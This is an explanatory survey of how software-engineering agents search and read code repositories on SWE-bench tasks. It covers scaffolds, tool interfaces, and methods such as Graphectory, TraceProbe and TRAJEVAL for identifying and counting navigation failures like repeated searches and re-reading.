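# Navigation Failures in the Trajectories of Software-Engineering Agents

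## How a coding agent moves through a repository

A software-engineering agent is a language model that fixes or extends a program by issuing commands. It searches the program's files, reads some of them, edits a few and runs tests. The files form a repository, and a large repository holds far more code than a model can take in at once, so the agent first has to find the files, functions and lines that must change. Researchers call this localization. Navigation is the route the agent takes to that code, and a navigation failure is a stretch of the route that wastes effort or ends at the wrong code.

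### The loop

A language model only produces text, so a second program, the scaffold, runs the commands the model writes. The scaffold sends the model the task, a description of the available commands and the record of the run so far. The model replies with a thought (a short passage of reasoning) and a command. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output, called the observation, to the record, and starts the cycle again. The full record of thoughts, commands and observations is the trajectory. This pattern is usually called ReAct, short for reasoning and acting.

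*SE-Agent* (2025), a paper on improving agents by reworking their past runs, includes a short trajectory that illustrates how an agent finds the code it needs to edit. The task concerns `_check_list_display_item`, a function in the Python web framework Django. The agent first searches for the name in a directory `src` and gets no match. It lists the files with `ls`, searches again in the directory `django`, and gets two matches in `django/contrib/admin/checks.py`. It opens that file, which has 1,116 lines, searches inside it, finds the name at lines 714 and 718, and jumps to line 718. Then it edits the function and submits. The agent used six of its eight steps to find the function. Its first search relied on a wrong guess about the repository's layout, but this wasted few steps because the agent checked the layout before searching again.

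A model can draw only on its training and the record, and the record has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text the model can process at one step. This text is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, introduced one of the most widely studied scaffolds and ran it with GPT-4 Turbo, which had a window of 128,000 tokens, and Claude 3 Opus, which had 200,000. They considered Llama 3's window of 8,000 tokens too small. Every observation takes up space in the window unless the scaffold removes it, even the output of a search that found nothing useful. SWE-agent always kept the last five observations whole and collapsed each older one into a single line.

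The other limit is on money or steps. Yang and colleagues allowed four dollars of model use per task, and when a run went over, the scaffold submitted whatever edits the agent had made so far. In *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the scaffolds' default limits of two dollars per task for SWE-agent and 100 rounds of the loop for OpenHands. Under either kind of limit, a long search leaves less of the budget for editing and testing.

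### The tasks

Much of the research on these agents uses SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 real GitHub issues (users' bug reports and requests for changes) from 12 Python repositories. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a breakdown in which Django accounts for 850 tasks and the algebra library SymPy for 386, together more than half of the set. Findings about how agents navigate on the full benchmark therefore largely reflect two well-known Python projects.

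For each task, the agent receives the text of the issue and a copy of the repository from before the fix. It does not receive the human-written fix, called the reference patch. When the run ends, the benchmark applies the agent's changes to the repository and runs a set of tests. The task counts as resolved if all of them pass. The result depends only on the final code, so an agent that wandered for forty steps before finding the right function gets the same result as one that went straight to it.

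Two subsets, Lite and Verified, appear throughout the literature. Lite was made for cheaper evaluation and has 300 tasks, which Yang and colleagues describe as self-contained fixes of functional bugs. Verified has 500 tasks screened by people. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, three annotators checked each task for clear issue text and suitable tests, but Epoch AI estimated that 5 to 10% were still faulty. A separate Multilingual set adds 300 tasks in nine programming languages.

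### The tools

Yang and colleagues introduced the term "agent-computer interface" for the commands a scaffold offers and how it returns their results. For navigation, how results are returned matters at least as much as which commands are available. Two search commands may accept the same query, but one may return ten lines and the other a thousand.

The oldest interface is the plain Linux shell. The agent types `ls` to list a directory, `find` to look for file names, `grep` to find lines that contain a given string, and `cat` to print a file. The shell returns raw text without limiting its length. Yang and colleagues give the example of a SymPy file with 3,093 lines, all of which `cat` would add to the record. They saw GPT-4-era agents move one directory at a time with chains of `cd`, `ls` and `cat`, which they call extremely inefficient. `grep` and `find` worked better but sometimes returned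 so many irrelevant matches that the useful one was hard to spot.

SWE-agent, introduced in 2024, gives the agent special commands for searching and reading a repository. `find_file` searches for file names, `search_dir` for a string in all files of a directory, and `search_file` for a string in one file. Each returns a short list of all matches, which is called summarized search. If a query has more than 50 matches, the command omits the list and suggests a narrower query. To read a file, the agent types `open` with a path and sees a window of at most 100 lines. `scroll_down` and `scroll_up` move the window, and `goto` moves it to a given line. The file viewer also shows the path, the length of the file, and the number of lines above and below the window. Yang and colleagues tested other forms of search, window sizes, and rules for handling old observations, and found that these choices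 affected how many tasks the agent resolved. The sections on the separate failures give the figures.

A view command with a line range replaces the moving window. The agent types a path with a first and a last line, say 700 and 760, and gets back those lines with their line numbers. The tool doesn't keep a position in the file, so the agent has to choose every range itself, and two ranges may well overlap.

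Other tools query the structure of the code instead of its text. The scaffold first parses the repository into syntax trees, which record where each class and function begins and what it contains. The agent can then ask for a class or method by name. A structural query for methods named `process` returns only those methods, while a text search returns every line containing the word, including comments. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) describes several such systems. AutoCodeRover offers commands such as `search_class` and `search_method`, for Python only, and shows at most three results in full per query. Prometheus loads the parsed code of 20 languages into a graph database, so that an agent can follow the relations between pieces of code. This kind of index can be used to find every call to a function, which a text search can only approximate.

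In the last family, a helper agent does the search. The main agent writes a request in ordinary language, and the scaffold starts a second agent with its own loop to carry it out. In OpenCode, an open-source command-line agent, the main agent can call a helper named "explore", which can read files and use the shell but by default has no access to the tools for writing. The main agent gets an answer without having to read through the search results, but it then works from a report on code it has not read itself.

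### What scaffolds of 2026 use

Structural tools have not replaced the shell, though they are more elaborate. Rombaut read the source code of 13 open-source scaffolds as it stood in early 2026 and found that eight rely on the model and a text search to find relevant code.

| How the scaffold finds code | Scaffolds in Rombaut's sample |
|---|---|
| The model runs `grep`, `find` or a similar text search | SWE-agent, OpenHands, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, Cline, mini-swe-agent, DARS-Agent, OpenCode |
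| The model queries classes and methods in parsed code | AutoCodeRover, Moatless Tools, DARS-Agent, Prometheus |
| The model follows relations in a graph database | Prometheus |
| The model searches by similarity of meaning | Moatless Tools |
| The scaffold ranks functions by how often failing tests run them | AutoCodeRover |
| The scaffold narrows from file to class to line in fixed stages | Agentless |
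| The user picks the files, with a ranked map of the repository as background | Aider |

The first row includes the command-line agents of OpenAI (Codex CLI) and Google (Gemini CLI). Five of the eight agents in the row can also start helper agents: Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, Cline, OpenCode and OpenHands. OpenCode also has an experimental link to a language server, the service that lets a code editor jump to the definition of a symbol. Unlike the others, Aider gives its model no tools, so the model never navigates, and if it works on the wrong file, it does so because the user chose that file.

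SWE-agent has changed since 2024. Rombaut counts 35 tools across its bundles, three of which load by default. SWE-agent's developers also released mini-swe-agent, which has a single tool, the shell. SWE-bench now uses mini-swe-agent for its standard comparison of models on the Verified tasks, and Vals AI, another evaluator, also gave models only a shell. The aim in both cases was for the score to reflect the model rather than the tools around it.

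Rombaut's study excludes closed-source products such as Claude Code and Cursor, so it covers only part of what programmers use. It also does not measure performance. Its finding that most scaffolds rely on `grep` shows what their developers chose, and perhaps that newer models cope with a bare shell better than GPT-4 Turbo did, but it does not show that text search finds code more reliably than a structural query. Because most scaffolds rely on `grep`, results about the 2024 commands may not apply to a current agent, which may have neither the 100-line window nor the 50-match limit.

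### One task, two routes

Liu and colleagues closely compare two runs on the same task, django-10973. The task began as a February 2019 ticket, *Use subprocess.run and PGPASSWORD for client in postgres backend*, in which Bowring (2019) proposed a simpler way for Django to pass a password to PostgreSQL's command-line client. The relevant code is in one file, `django/db/backends/postgresql/client.py`.

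Both runs used SWE-agent, one with Devstral-Small, an open 24-billion-parameter model that specializes in code, and the other with DeepSeek-V3, a general model with 671 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues treat a repository as nested levels, where directories contain files and files contain blocks of code, and they track whether each command moves the agent down a level or back up.

With Devstral-Small, the agent moved down the directory tree one level at a time and reached `client.py` by step 4. With DeepSeek-V3, it went down at step 1, came back up at step 2, and went down again over steps 3 to 6 until it reached the same file. Along the way it searched two sibling subdirectories. The file could be in only one of them, so at least one of these searches was a detour.

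The two routes show the difference between good and poor navigation on a small scale. On the first, each observation narrowed the search area, and the agent used it to choose the next command. On the second, the agent entered one part of the directory tree, had to back out, and lost two steps. Liu and colleagues attribute the detour to a weak reading of the issue and poor use of the tools. The ticket may also have contributed. Bowring wrote the module's name as `django.db.backends.postgres.client`, but the real directory is `postgresql`, so a search for the exact path in the ticket would find nothing. This is a guess, and it cannot be the whole explanation, because both models worked from the same task and only one took the detour.

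After localization, the agent that had navigated well edited badly. It wrote a test to reproduce the problem (step 5), changed `client.py` line by line (steps 6 to 8), tried the same failing edit twice (steps 9 and 10), went back to view and change another block of the file (steps 11 and 12), ran its test, and submitted at step 15. The agent that had wandered made its change in a single edit at step 7, ran no tests, and finished at step 9. Both patches resolved the issue and were nearly alike.

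The run with the cleaner route took six more steps, and the benchmark counts both runs equally as successes. Neither a run's length nor its result shows how well the agent navigated. Someone has to read the steps to assess that, and interpreting them takes judgement. Liu and colleagues note that looking into several neighbouring directories can also be a deliberate way to gather context, which on other tasks helps an agent find the right place sooner. One run per model on one task is also too little to show which model navigates better in general.

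A detour of two steps did no harm here. Five kinds of failure can cost a good deal more:

1. The agent repeats a search it has already made, or inspects every match of a broad one.
2. It scrolls through a file window by window, or reads overlapping ranges of the same lines.
3. It opens code that looks right for the issue, and edits it, when the fault lies elsewhere.
4. It starts editing before it has seen enough, or goes on exploring after it has.
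5. It loses track of code it has already viewed, and works from a faulty picture of it or reads it again.

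## How navigation failures are identified and counted

To count navigation failures, researchers must decide which steps in a trajectory were mistakes. Some read the runs themselves, and some ask a second model to name the cause of each failure. Others write rules that a program can apply to thousands of runs, or compare the code an agent touched with the code in the reference patch. The choice of method affects the count, because the same run can be a navigation failure under one method and a coding error under another.

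### Labels from a second model

In 2024, Yang and colleagues defined nine categories of failure for SWE-agent and used GPT-4o to assign each of 248 unresolved runs to one category. The runs came from GPT-4 Turbo on the Lite tasks. Two categories for incorrect or overly narrow patches accounted for 52.0% of the runs, and a category for accumulated failed edits accounted for another 23.4%. The other six categories cover the rest, so at most a quarter of the runs can be labeled as poor navigation.

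GPT-4o agreed with the researchers on 13 of the 15 runs they had labeled by hand (87%). With so few runs, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 62% to 96%.

Giving each run a single label also hides cases where several causes contributed to the failure. Suppose an agent spends 25 steps in the wrong files, finds the right one late, and writes a hasty fix in its remaining steps. One reader could reasonably blame the search and another the fix. Many such runs probably end up in the incorrect-patch category, since a bad patch is the easiest problem to see at the end of a log.

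### Reading runs by hand

Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, converted the logs of RepairAgent, AutoCodeRover and OpenHands into a common format of thoughts, actions and results, and studied 120 runs. A reader can then check at each step whether the action carries out the thought before it, and whether the next thought takes account of the result. An agent fails the first check if it writes "the bug must be in the parser" and then opens the renderer, and the second if it repeats a search that returned no matches. Rules based only on commands would miss the first mistake, because opening the renderer is an ordinary command.

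Hand coding is slow, though. Liu and colleagues point out that *Understanding Software Engineering Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (Ceka, Pujar and colleagues, 2025) examined bug localization by hand on only 20 of the 500 Verified tasks. In *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025), Simiao Liu and a separate group derived 25 fine-grained failure types from 150 tasks, an average of six tasks per type.

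People also disagree with each other, and with any rule, more often as the categories get finer. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed rule to sort 914 failed SWE-agent runs in which the agent had edited the right functions. A second author labeled 100 of these runs without seeing the rule's output. The two sets of labels matched on 90% of runs with three broad classes (Cohen's kappa 0.80) and on 77% with six categories (kappa 0.68). Kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect. All ten disagreements over the broad classes went in the same direction, so the rule was biased and not just noisy. A percentage for a narrow category is therefore less reliable than one for a broad class, whether a person or a rule assigned the labels.

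### Turning a run into a graph

Liu and colleagues wanted a method that could cover thousands of runs. Their program, Graphectory, turns a trajectory into a graph, with a point (node) for each distinct action and arrows (edges) between them. It splits a chain of shell commands into its parts and counts two actions as the same if they use the same tool with the same arguments. Temporal edges lead from each action to the next. Structural edges lead from an action on a larger unit of the repository to an action on something inside it, from a directory to a file or from a file to a block of code.

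Suppose an agent lists the directory `src`, opens `src/a.py`, opens `src/b.py`, and then opens `src/a.py` again. It took four steps, but the graph has three nodes because both views of `a.py` are the same action. Three temporal edges connect the nodes in the order the agent visited them. The last edge forms a loop because it leads back to an existing node, so the loop count is 1. Structural edges lead from `src` to each of the two files. The breadth is the largest number of structural edges that leave any one node, which is 2 here.

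Of the two django-10973 runs described earlier, the one with DeepSeek-V3 has a breadth of 2, which reflects its detour. The loops are in the run with Devstral-Small, where the agent repeated a failed edit and then reopened a file. Loop count therefore includes both editing and navigation problems, and someone has to check which actions the agent repeated to tell them apart.

Graphectory also labels each action with a phase: localization (L), patching (P) or validation (V). The same command can belong to different phases. For example, a `grep` before any edit counts as localization, while a `grep` in a test file after an edit counts as validation. Two of the researchers and GPT-5 assigned the phases independently, and the two researchers resolved the disagreements. Each run can then be written as a short string of phases. The Devstral-Small run is L5 P5 L P V, which means five localization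 actions, five patching actions, then one action each of localization, patching and validation. The DeepSeek-V3 run is L6 P. A program can search these strings for a very long series of localization actions, or for a return from patching to localization.

To find patterns worth counting, Liu and colleagues started with four rough warning signs: a large loop, movement against the directory hierarchy, a long stretch in one phase, and a failed action. They drew a sample of 15% of their graphs, half of them from resolved runs, and read the runs to see which warnings pointed to real waste. None of the warnings in the validation phase did, so the warning signs alone would have overstated the problem. The reading produced nine anti-patterns, meaning recurring sequences that suggest waste or trouble. Five concern editing and four concern navigation:

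| Anti-pattern | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| RepeatedView | Returns to a file or region it has already viewed |
| ZoomOut | Moves from a deeper level of the repository back to a shallower one |
| Scroll | Views overlapping line ranges of one file |
| OverlyDeepZoom | Keeps viewing files in one place without editing the files it views |

They then searched for these patterns in 4,000 runs, which came from SWE-agent and OpenHands, each with four models, on the 500 Verified tasks. The automated analyses took less than four minutes, but the definitions cannot account for why an agent takes a step. An agent that reads several helper files to understand a function, and rightly leaves them unchanged, would look much like a case of OverlyDeepZoom.

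### Exact rules over a list of actions

*What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceProbe, a tool for comparing coding agents whose logs are in different formats. TraceProbe represents each run as a list and applies rules with fixed thresholds. Shu, Chong and colleagues ran it on 2,500 SWE-bench Verified trajectories from Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode with the models Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.

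The program first classifies each step as one of nine action types, such as reading a file, writing a file, searching, or running a command. It then labels the step's effect. A write "survived" if it is still in place at the end of the run, and is "reverted" if a later write to the file replaced it. A read or search is "justified" if it touches a file in the reference patch, and "off-anchor" if it succeeds but touches only other files. The program assigns these labels without a model's judgement, so the same logs always produce the same labels.

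Three of its rules directly concern navigation. A search loop is ten or more searches or file reads in a row, with no write or test command in between. Re-read churn is reading the same file at least three times within ten actions without writing to it. A redundant search is the same query sent twice within ten actions.

These rules are exact, which makes them easy to check but also easy to dispute. A search loop is counted at the tenth read in a row, though nothing about the agent's understanding changes between the ninth and the tenth. Re-read churn is counted by file path alone, so an agent that reads lines 1 to 200 of a file, then 201 to 400, then 401 to 600 triggers it without reading any line twice.

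Shu and colleagues also compare runs in pairs. Their program takes a failed run and a resolved run of the same task and finds the longest series of matching actions that appears in the same order in both. The unmatched actions show where the two runs diverged. Comparing runs of the same task keeps its difficulty fixed, which a simple count over all runs does not. But the verdict depends on which resolved run is used as the reference. When they switched to the shortest resolved run for each task, the verdict on file choice changed in 0.69% of comparisons and the verdict on the stability of edits in 22.1%.

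Two runs can also diverge without either making a mistake. With GPT-5.4 in Codex and OpenCode, the failed and resolved runs chose different files in 95.0% of comparisons. The figure was 93.0% in a broader comparison of the same two scaffolds, so the difference in files is almost no help in explaining why a run failed. Shu and colleagues conclude that file choice is too coarse a measure and that function choice is more informative.

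### Comparing a run with the reference patch

Kim and colleagues measure how much of the relevant code an agent reached. Their program, TRAJEVAL, counts files and functions as relevant if the reference patch changes them, and compares them with what the agent viewed and edited. They applied it to 16,758 runs of SWE-agent, OpenHands and the shell-only LiveSWEAgent. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and from PolyBench Verified, a set of 382 tasks in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript.

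Let $R$ be the set of relevant items and $A$ the set of items the agent touched. The overlap $R \cap A$ contains the items in both sets, and vertical bars stand for the number of items in a set. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|R \cap A|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|R \cap A|}{|R|}$$

Precision is the share of what the agent touched that was relevant. Recall is the share of the relevant items that the agent touched. TRAJEVAL computes both at three stages:

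| Stage | Relevant items ($R$) | Items the agent touched ($A$) |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Files that the reference patch changes | Files the agent viewed |
| Read | Functions that the reference patch changes | Functions that appeared in the agent's observations |
| Edit | Functions that the reference patch changes | Functions the agent edited |

For each failed run, TRAJEVAL checks the recall values in order and stops at the first one below 0.5:

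1. If search recall is below 0.5, the run is a Search failure.
2. If search recall is high enough but read recall is below 0.5, it is a Read failure.
3. If read recall is also high enough but edit recall is below 0.5, it is an Edit-Target failure.
4. If all three are at least 0.5 and the patch still fails the tests, it is an Edit-Quality failure.

Suppose the reference patch changes two functions in one file. An agent opens ten files, including that one, and reads both functions, but it edits a different function. Search precision is 0.1 (1/10) because only one of the ten files was relevant. Search recall is 1 (1/1), read recall is 1 (2/2), and edit recall is 0 (0/2). The run passes the search and read checks but fails the edit check, so TRAJEVAL records an Edit-Target failure. The nine irrelevant files lower precision but don't affect the category, which depends only on recall.

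The 0.5 threshold is lenient because the reference patches are small, changing 1.4 files and 2.1 functions on average. On many tasks, an agent passes a check with half of what it needed. If the patch changes two functions and the agent edits only one, edit recall is exactly 0.5, and the failure counts as Edit-Quality even though the agent never edited the second function. When Kim and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.7, the Search share of GPT-5's failures with SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified rose from 6.7% to 18.4%. Edit-Quality remained the largest category for the five stronger models at every threshold they tried, so that ranking is fairly reliable, though the percentages are less so.

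TRAJEVAL also counts edits that the agent later abandoned. In a GPT-5 run on django-11848, the agent changed the right file twice, then failed at two further edits and submitted a patch to an unrelated file. Kim and colleagues classify this as Edit-Quality because the agent had reached the right code.

### When the reference patch is a poor yardstick

A bug can have valid fixes in different places. Kim and colleagues looked at 350 tasks that at least two models had resolved. On every task, the successful patches had at least one changed function in common, and on 93.7% they changed exactly the same functions. In one exception, the agent resolved the task by editing `contenttypes/fields.py`, while the reference patch changed `fields/__init__.py`. If that agent had made a small mistake and failed the tests, TRAJEVAL would have attributed the failure to the agent's choice of location.

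Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the 350 tasks are also the easier ones. Nobody can compare successful patches on a task that no model has resolved, and many of the failures that TRAJEVAL sorts come from such tasks.

A larger problem is that a programmer usually has to read more code than the patch changes. Kim and colleagues reran their analysis with a wider reference that added the changed function's callers and callees, along with their files. A typical reference grew from one file to about twelve. Mean search recall fell from 0.756 to 0.292, and 4,379 failed runs moved from the later categories to Search. By the published counts, Search's share of all failed runs rose from about 30% to about 72%. Extending the reference instead to all functions in the changed file put 94.5% of runs in the Read category, because such a file has 102 functions on average.

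Kim and colleagues defend the narrow reference by arguing that an agent certainly needed the files the patch changed, while a calling function might only have helped. That is reasonable, and the choice of reference did not change the ranking of models by recall. It can change whether a claim such as "most failures are not navigation failures" is true, so such a claim needs to define the code an agent had to see.

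Precision is also too narrow, because it treats only the files in the patch as relevant. Average search precision for each scaffold was between 0.08 and 0.12, so about one in ten viewed files was in the patch. Kim and colleagues call this over-exploration. Some of it surely is, but the measure also counts as irrelevant any tests, callers and base classes outside the patch that an agent read for good reason.

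TRAJEVAL leaves out failures in which the agent stopped before it produced observations or edits that the program could parse. With SWE-agent on the Verified tasks, the analysis includes 163 of GPT-5's 170 failures, but only 253 of about 434 for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. An agent that never issued a usable command did not find the right file either, so the Search share for the weakest models is probably too low.

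### Sampling error

Many claims about tools rest on ablations, experiments in which researchers change one part of a system and run it again. Yang and colleagues tested SWE-agent's interface this way, using GPT-4 Turbo on the 300 Lite tasks. The full system resolved 18% of them.

A different set of 300 tasks from the same source would have given a somewhat different figure. The usual estimate of that variation, the standard error, is

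$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.18 \times 0.82}{300}} \approx 0.022$$

where $p$ is the share of resolved tasks and $n$ the number of tasks. That is 2.2 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from about 14% to 22%. A gap of three points between two versions of the system is a matter of nine tasks. If each version had its own set of 300 tasks, the standard error of the gap would itself be about three points.

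Both versions ran on the same tasks, which reduces the uncertainty because only tasks whose outcome changed count in the comparison. An experiment by Kim and colleagues shows how much uncertainty remains. They ran GPT-5 on the 500 Verified tasks with an added message that certain files were relevant. It resolved 39 tasks it had failed before and failed 24 it had resolved, for a net gain of 15 tasks, or 3.0 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 8% of the time. They estimate that 500 tasks give only an even chance of detecting a true gain of three points.

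On 300 tasks, a drop of two or three points in an ablation of SWE-agent is weak evidence by itself. A drop of six points is stronger evidence, but judging it still requires the number of tasks gained and lost. Models also give different answers on different attempts. Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent six times on the Lite tasks and found that the average score stayed fairly steady while results on individual tasks changed considerably.

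### Flawed tests and remembered fixes

All these methods except plain reading rely on the benchmark's tests to identify failed runs, at least when researchers compare failures with successes. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed, which make up 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that reject correct solutions.

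That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full 500, even if every problem outside the audit is sound. Epoch AI's estimate was lower, at 5 to 10%. OpenAI chose the problems because models kept failing them, so the 59.4% can't be generalized to the whole benchmark. But these problems matter most in a study of failures because they supply a large part of the failed runs. If an agent finds the right function and fixes it correctly but a faulty test rejects the patch, TRAJEVAL counts the run as an Edit-Quality failure. Faulty tests therefore inflate that category and make navigation's share of failures look smaller than it is.

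OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that has memorized where a bug was doesn't need to search the repository for it. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) gave models the text of an issue and asked for the path of the buggy file, without showing them the repository. Models named the correct file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, but at most 53% of the time on repositories outside SWE-bench.

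The second figure shows that a model can guess well without remembering the particular fix. Issues often name a module, and a model that knows a public project can work out the rest. But the gap between the two figures suggests that memory contributes to the first. If so, navigation is easier on SWE-bench than on a company's private code. The case for judging navigation against the reference patch is also weaker, because if several models learned the same fix in training, their agreement on which functions to change is poor evidence that no other valid fix exists.

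### Anti-patterns in successful runs

Even a perfect count of anti-patterns would not be a count of failures. Shu and colleagues report how often each of their rules was triggered in resolved and in failed runs, and on tasks that people could fix in under 15 minutes (easy) or that took them more than an hour (hard):

| Rule | Resolved runs | Failed runs | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
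| Search loop | 41.1% | 56.1% | 34.2% | 67.6% |
| Re-read churn | 34.0% | 44.7% | 25.5% | 51.6% |
| Redundant search | 9.6% | 11.4% | 7.7% | 12.9% |

Search loops are more common in failed runs, but they are also common in successful ones, so a loop alone does not reliably predict failure. About 66% of runs with a loop resolved their task, compared with 78% of runs without one, as calculated from the published counts.

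Difficulty accounts for at least part of the remaining gap. The agents failed 15% of runs on easy tasks and 60% on hard ones, where they also searched longer. A hard task can cause both the long search and the failure, even if the search itself does no harm. Shu and colleagues therefore treat their rules as signs that a task may be hard and as a way to find runs worth reading. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, search loops were again more common in failed runs, but redundant searches were now more common in resolved ones.

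Liu and colleagues also found that their navigation anti-patterns were widespread in resolved runs, though less so than in unresolved ones. Claude Sonnet 4 resolved more tasks than weaker models but also showed more of the patterns. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its long reasoning and broad exploration, which helped on hard problems and were wasted on others. Their counting method may also contribute, because they count a run if a pattern occurs in it at least once, and a pattern has more chances to occur in a longer run.

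Graph size is no better as a sign of failure. For most models, unresolved runs had more nodes and loops than resolved ones, but for Claude Sonnet 4 the difference was mostly not significant. A long run with many loops often means that an agent using a weak model is lost, but one using Claude Sonnet 4 could just as well be gathering context and testing its patch. To find out whether a pattern does harm, researchers have to interrupt it and see whether the agent resolves more tasks, as Liu and colleagues did in a later experiment with warnings during the run.

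## Repeated and exhaustive searching

An agent can waste searches by repeating a query, by rewording a failed query without using anything from the last result, or by opening every match for a query one by one. All three fill a trajectory with search commands, but they have different causes, so a tool that stops one may not affect the others.

*CodeGrep* (2026) describes an agent working on django-15278 that repeatedly searched for `oauth2`, a name in the issue that comes from a third-party package. The paper introduces a model that finds relevant code and passes hints to a coding agent. Without hints, the agent ran six `find` and `grep` commands in a row for that name, from step 4 to step 9. It then rewrote its plan, searched four times for `AddField`, opened a test file, and ended without a working fix after 74 actions. With hints, the same agent opened `related.py` at step 6 and resolved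 the task in 15 actions. This is a single task used to illustrate a new tool, so it can't show how common the problem is.

### Why agents search again

If no file has changed, `grep` with the same arguments prints the same lines, so repeating a query adds no information unless the earlier output has left the agent's context. This happens in SWE-agent, which keeps only the last five observations in full. An agent that repeats a query from eight steps ago uses an extra step but recovers text it could no longer see.

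Uninformative results are a more likely cause of the useless repeats. An empty result shows only that the exact string is absent from the files searched. The name may have another spelling, be in another directory, or belong to a different project, and the agent can't tell which. An oversized result may contain the right line among hundreds of others. Bouzenia and Pradel saw repeated searches in all three agents they studied. Some repeats followed a failed search, and others occurred after the agent had found something but not acted on it. This supports the explanation for some repeats but doesn't establish how many.

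*RepoNav* (2026) argues that even successful searches give the agent little help in choosing the next step, because flat lists of code fragments and raw shell output leave it to work out the structure of the repository. The evidence for changing the interface is indirect. Some comes from *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which looked for retrievals that returned only code the agent already had. In mini-SWE-agent, which offers only a shell, the agent often printed a broad region with `cat` and then went back for part of it with `grep -n` or `sed -n`, because `cat` prints no line numbers. Over 300 tasks, it made between 255 and 897 such retrievals within unbroken stretches of searching and reading, depending on the model. Claude Code, whose read tool prints line numbers, made 171. Missing line numbers give an agent a clear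 reason to search again, though the two scaffolds also differ in other ways.

A third possible cause is the agent's record of its earlier steps. A language model continues the text it receives, so three identical searches in the record might make a fourth more likely. This is conjecture. Bouzenia and Pradel write that repetition may induce unproductive loops, but their data only show that repetition and failure occur together. One could test this directly by taking a record that ends in several repeated searches, deleting all but one, and comparing how often the model sends the query again with the full and shortened records.

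### Repeats and ignored results in three early agents

Bouzenia and Pradel's figures come from 40 runs each of RepairAgent, AutoCodeRover and OpenHands. About ten of each agent's runs succeeded. RepairAgent used GPT-3.5 and worked on Java bugs from Defects4J, while the other two worked on SWE-bench Lite. The researchers labeled how each step related to the next. They called an action a repetition if the agent took it again with parameters that were the same in wording or meaning. They labeled a result "no influence" if it had little or no effect on the next action.

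| Agent | Repeated actions, successful runs | Repeated actions, failed runs | Results with no influence, successful runs | Results with no influence, failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 5.3% | 11.3% | 0.9% | 6.5% |
| OpenHands | 0.5% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| AutoCodeRover | 0.0% | 7.3% | 21.7% | 27.2% |

Both problems were more common in failed runs for all three agents. But the percentages cover every kind of action, including test runs and attempted fixes, so they don't measure repeated searching alone. They also leave out cases where an agent alternates between two queries, since only consecutive actions count. AutoCodeRover's runs averaged six steps, so its 7.3% is based on about ten repetitions.

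AutoCodeRover also stands out because about a quarter of its results had no influence on the next action, even in successful runs. This may be because it retrieves code, locates the fault and writes a fix in a fixed order, and may move to the next stage whatever the last search returned. If so, an ignored result is partly due to the scaffold and is less of a warning sign than it would be in OpenHands.

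It is also unclear whether repetition causes failure. RepairAgent's failed runs averaged 40 steps and its successful runs 22. An agent still working at step 35 has already tried the obvious actions, so the repetition may result from a hard bug rather than cause the failure.

Rewording without learning is harder to count than exact repetition because the commands look different. Bouzenia and Pradel label a change from a search for "error handling" to a search for "error handling in function X" as a refinement. If "function X" appeared in the last result, the agent learned something from it, but if the agent guessed the name, the new search is no more likely to succeed than the one before. A person has to read the agent's thought and the search result to tell which happened. The nearest available figure for rewording without learning is the share of results with no influence.

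An agent that keeps searching the same files can sometimes make progress by running the failing code instead, which produces information that another search cannot. On django-10924, OpenHands spent its first six steps on the implementation of `FilePathField`, then turned to reproducing the issue at step 7. Bouzenia and Pradel cite this as an example of a useful change of direction.

### What happened when agents could step through matches

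In a 2024 ablation, Yang and colleagues changed only how SWE-agent searched, keeping its file viewer and editor the same. They ran the agent with GPT-4 Turbo on the 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks.

| Search interface | Tasks resolved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Summarized search (one list of all matches) | 54 | 18.0% |
| No special search commands | 47 | 15.7% |
| Iterative search (one match at a time) | 36 | 12.0% |

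Without the special commands, the agent could still use `grep` and `find`. Iterative search copied the search box of editors such as Vim and VSCode. It showed one matching line at a time with some lines around it, and the agent typed `next` or `prev` to move between matches. The advantage was that the agent could start editing as soon as it saw the right code. But when a query had many matches, the agent tended to call `next` until it had inspected all of them, which could use up the four-dollar budget or the context window before it had written a fix.

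In an example from Yang and colleagues, a `search_dir` for `APPARENT_ZENITH_MODELS` in pvlib, a Python library for modeling solar power, reports four matches: one in a file of release notes, two in `atmosphere.py` and one in `location.py`. This summary lets the agent skip the release notes without opening them, and a `search_file` in `atmosphere.py` then prints the two matching lines. With iterative search, the agent would have to visit the matches one by one to learn the same thing. That is manageable for four matches, but 40 matches would take 40 calls to the model, while the successful runs of SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo took a median of 12 steps in total.

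A programmer can skim 40 matches in seconds and ignore most of them. Yang and colleagues point out that for a model, all content uses a fixed amount of memory and computation. The search design may also have encouraged agents to go through every match, because an agent that sees one match at a time cannot compare it with later ones, and `next` is always available, though this is a guess about the model's behavior. The ablation shows that agents resolved fewer tasks with iterative search, but the explanation comes from reading runs.

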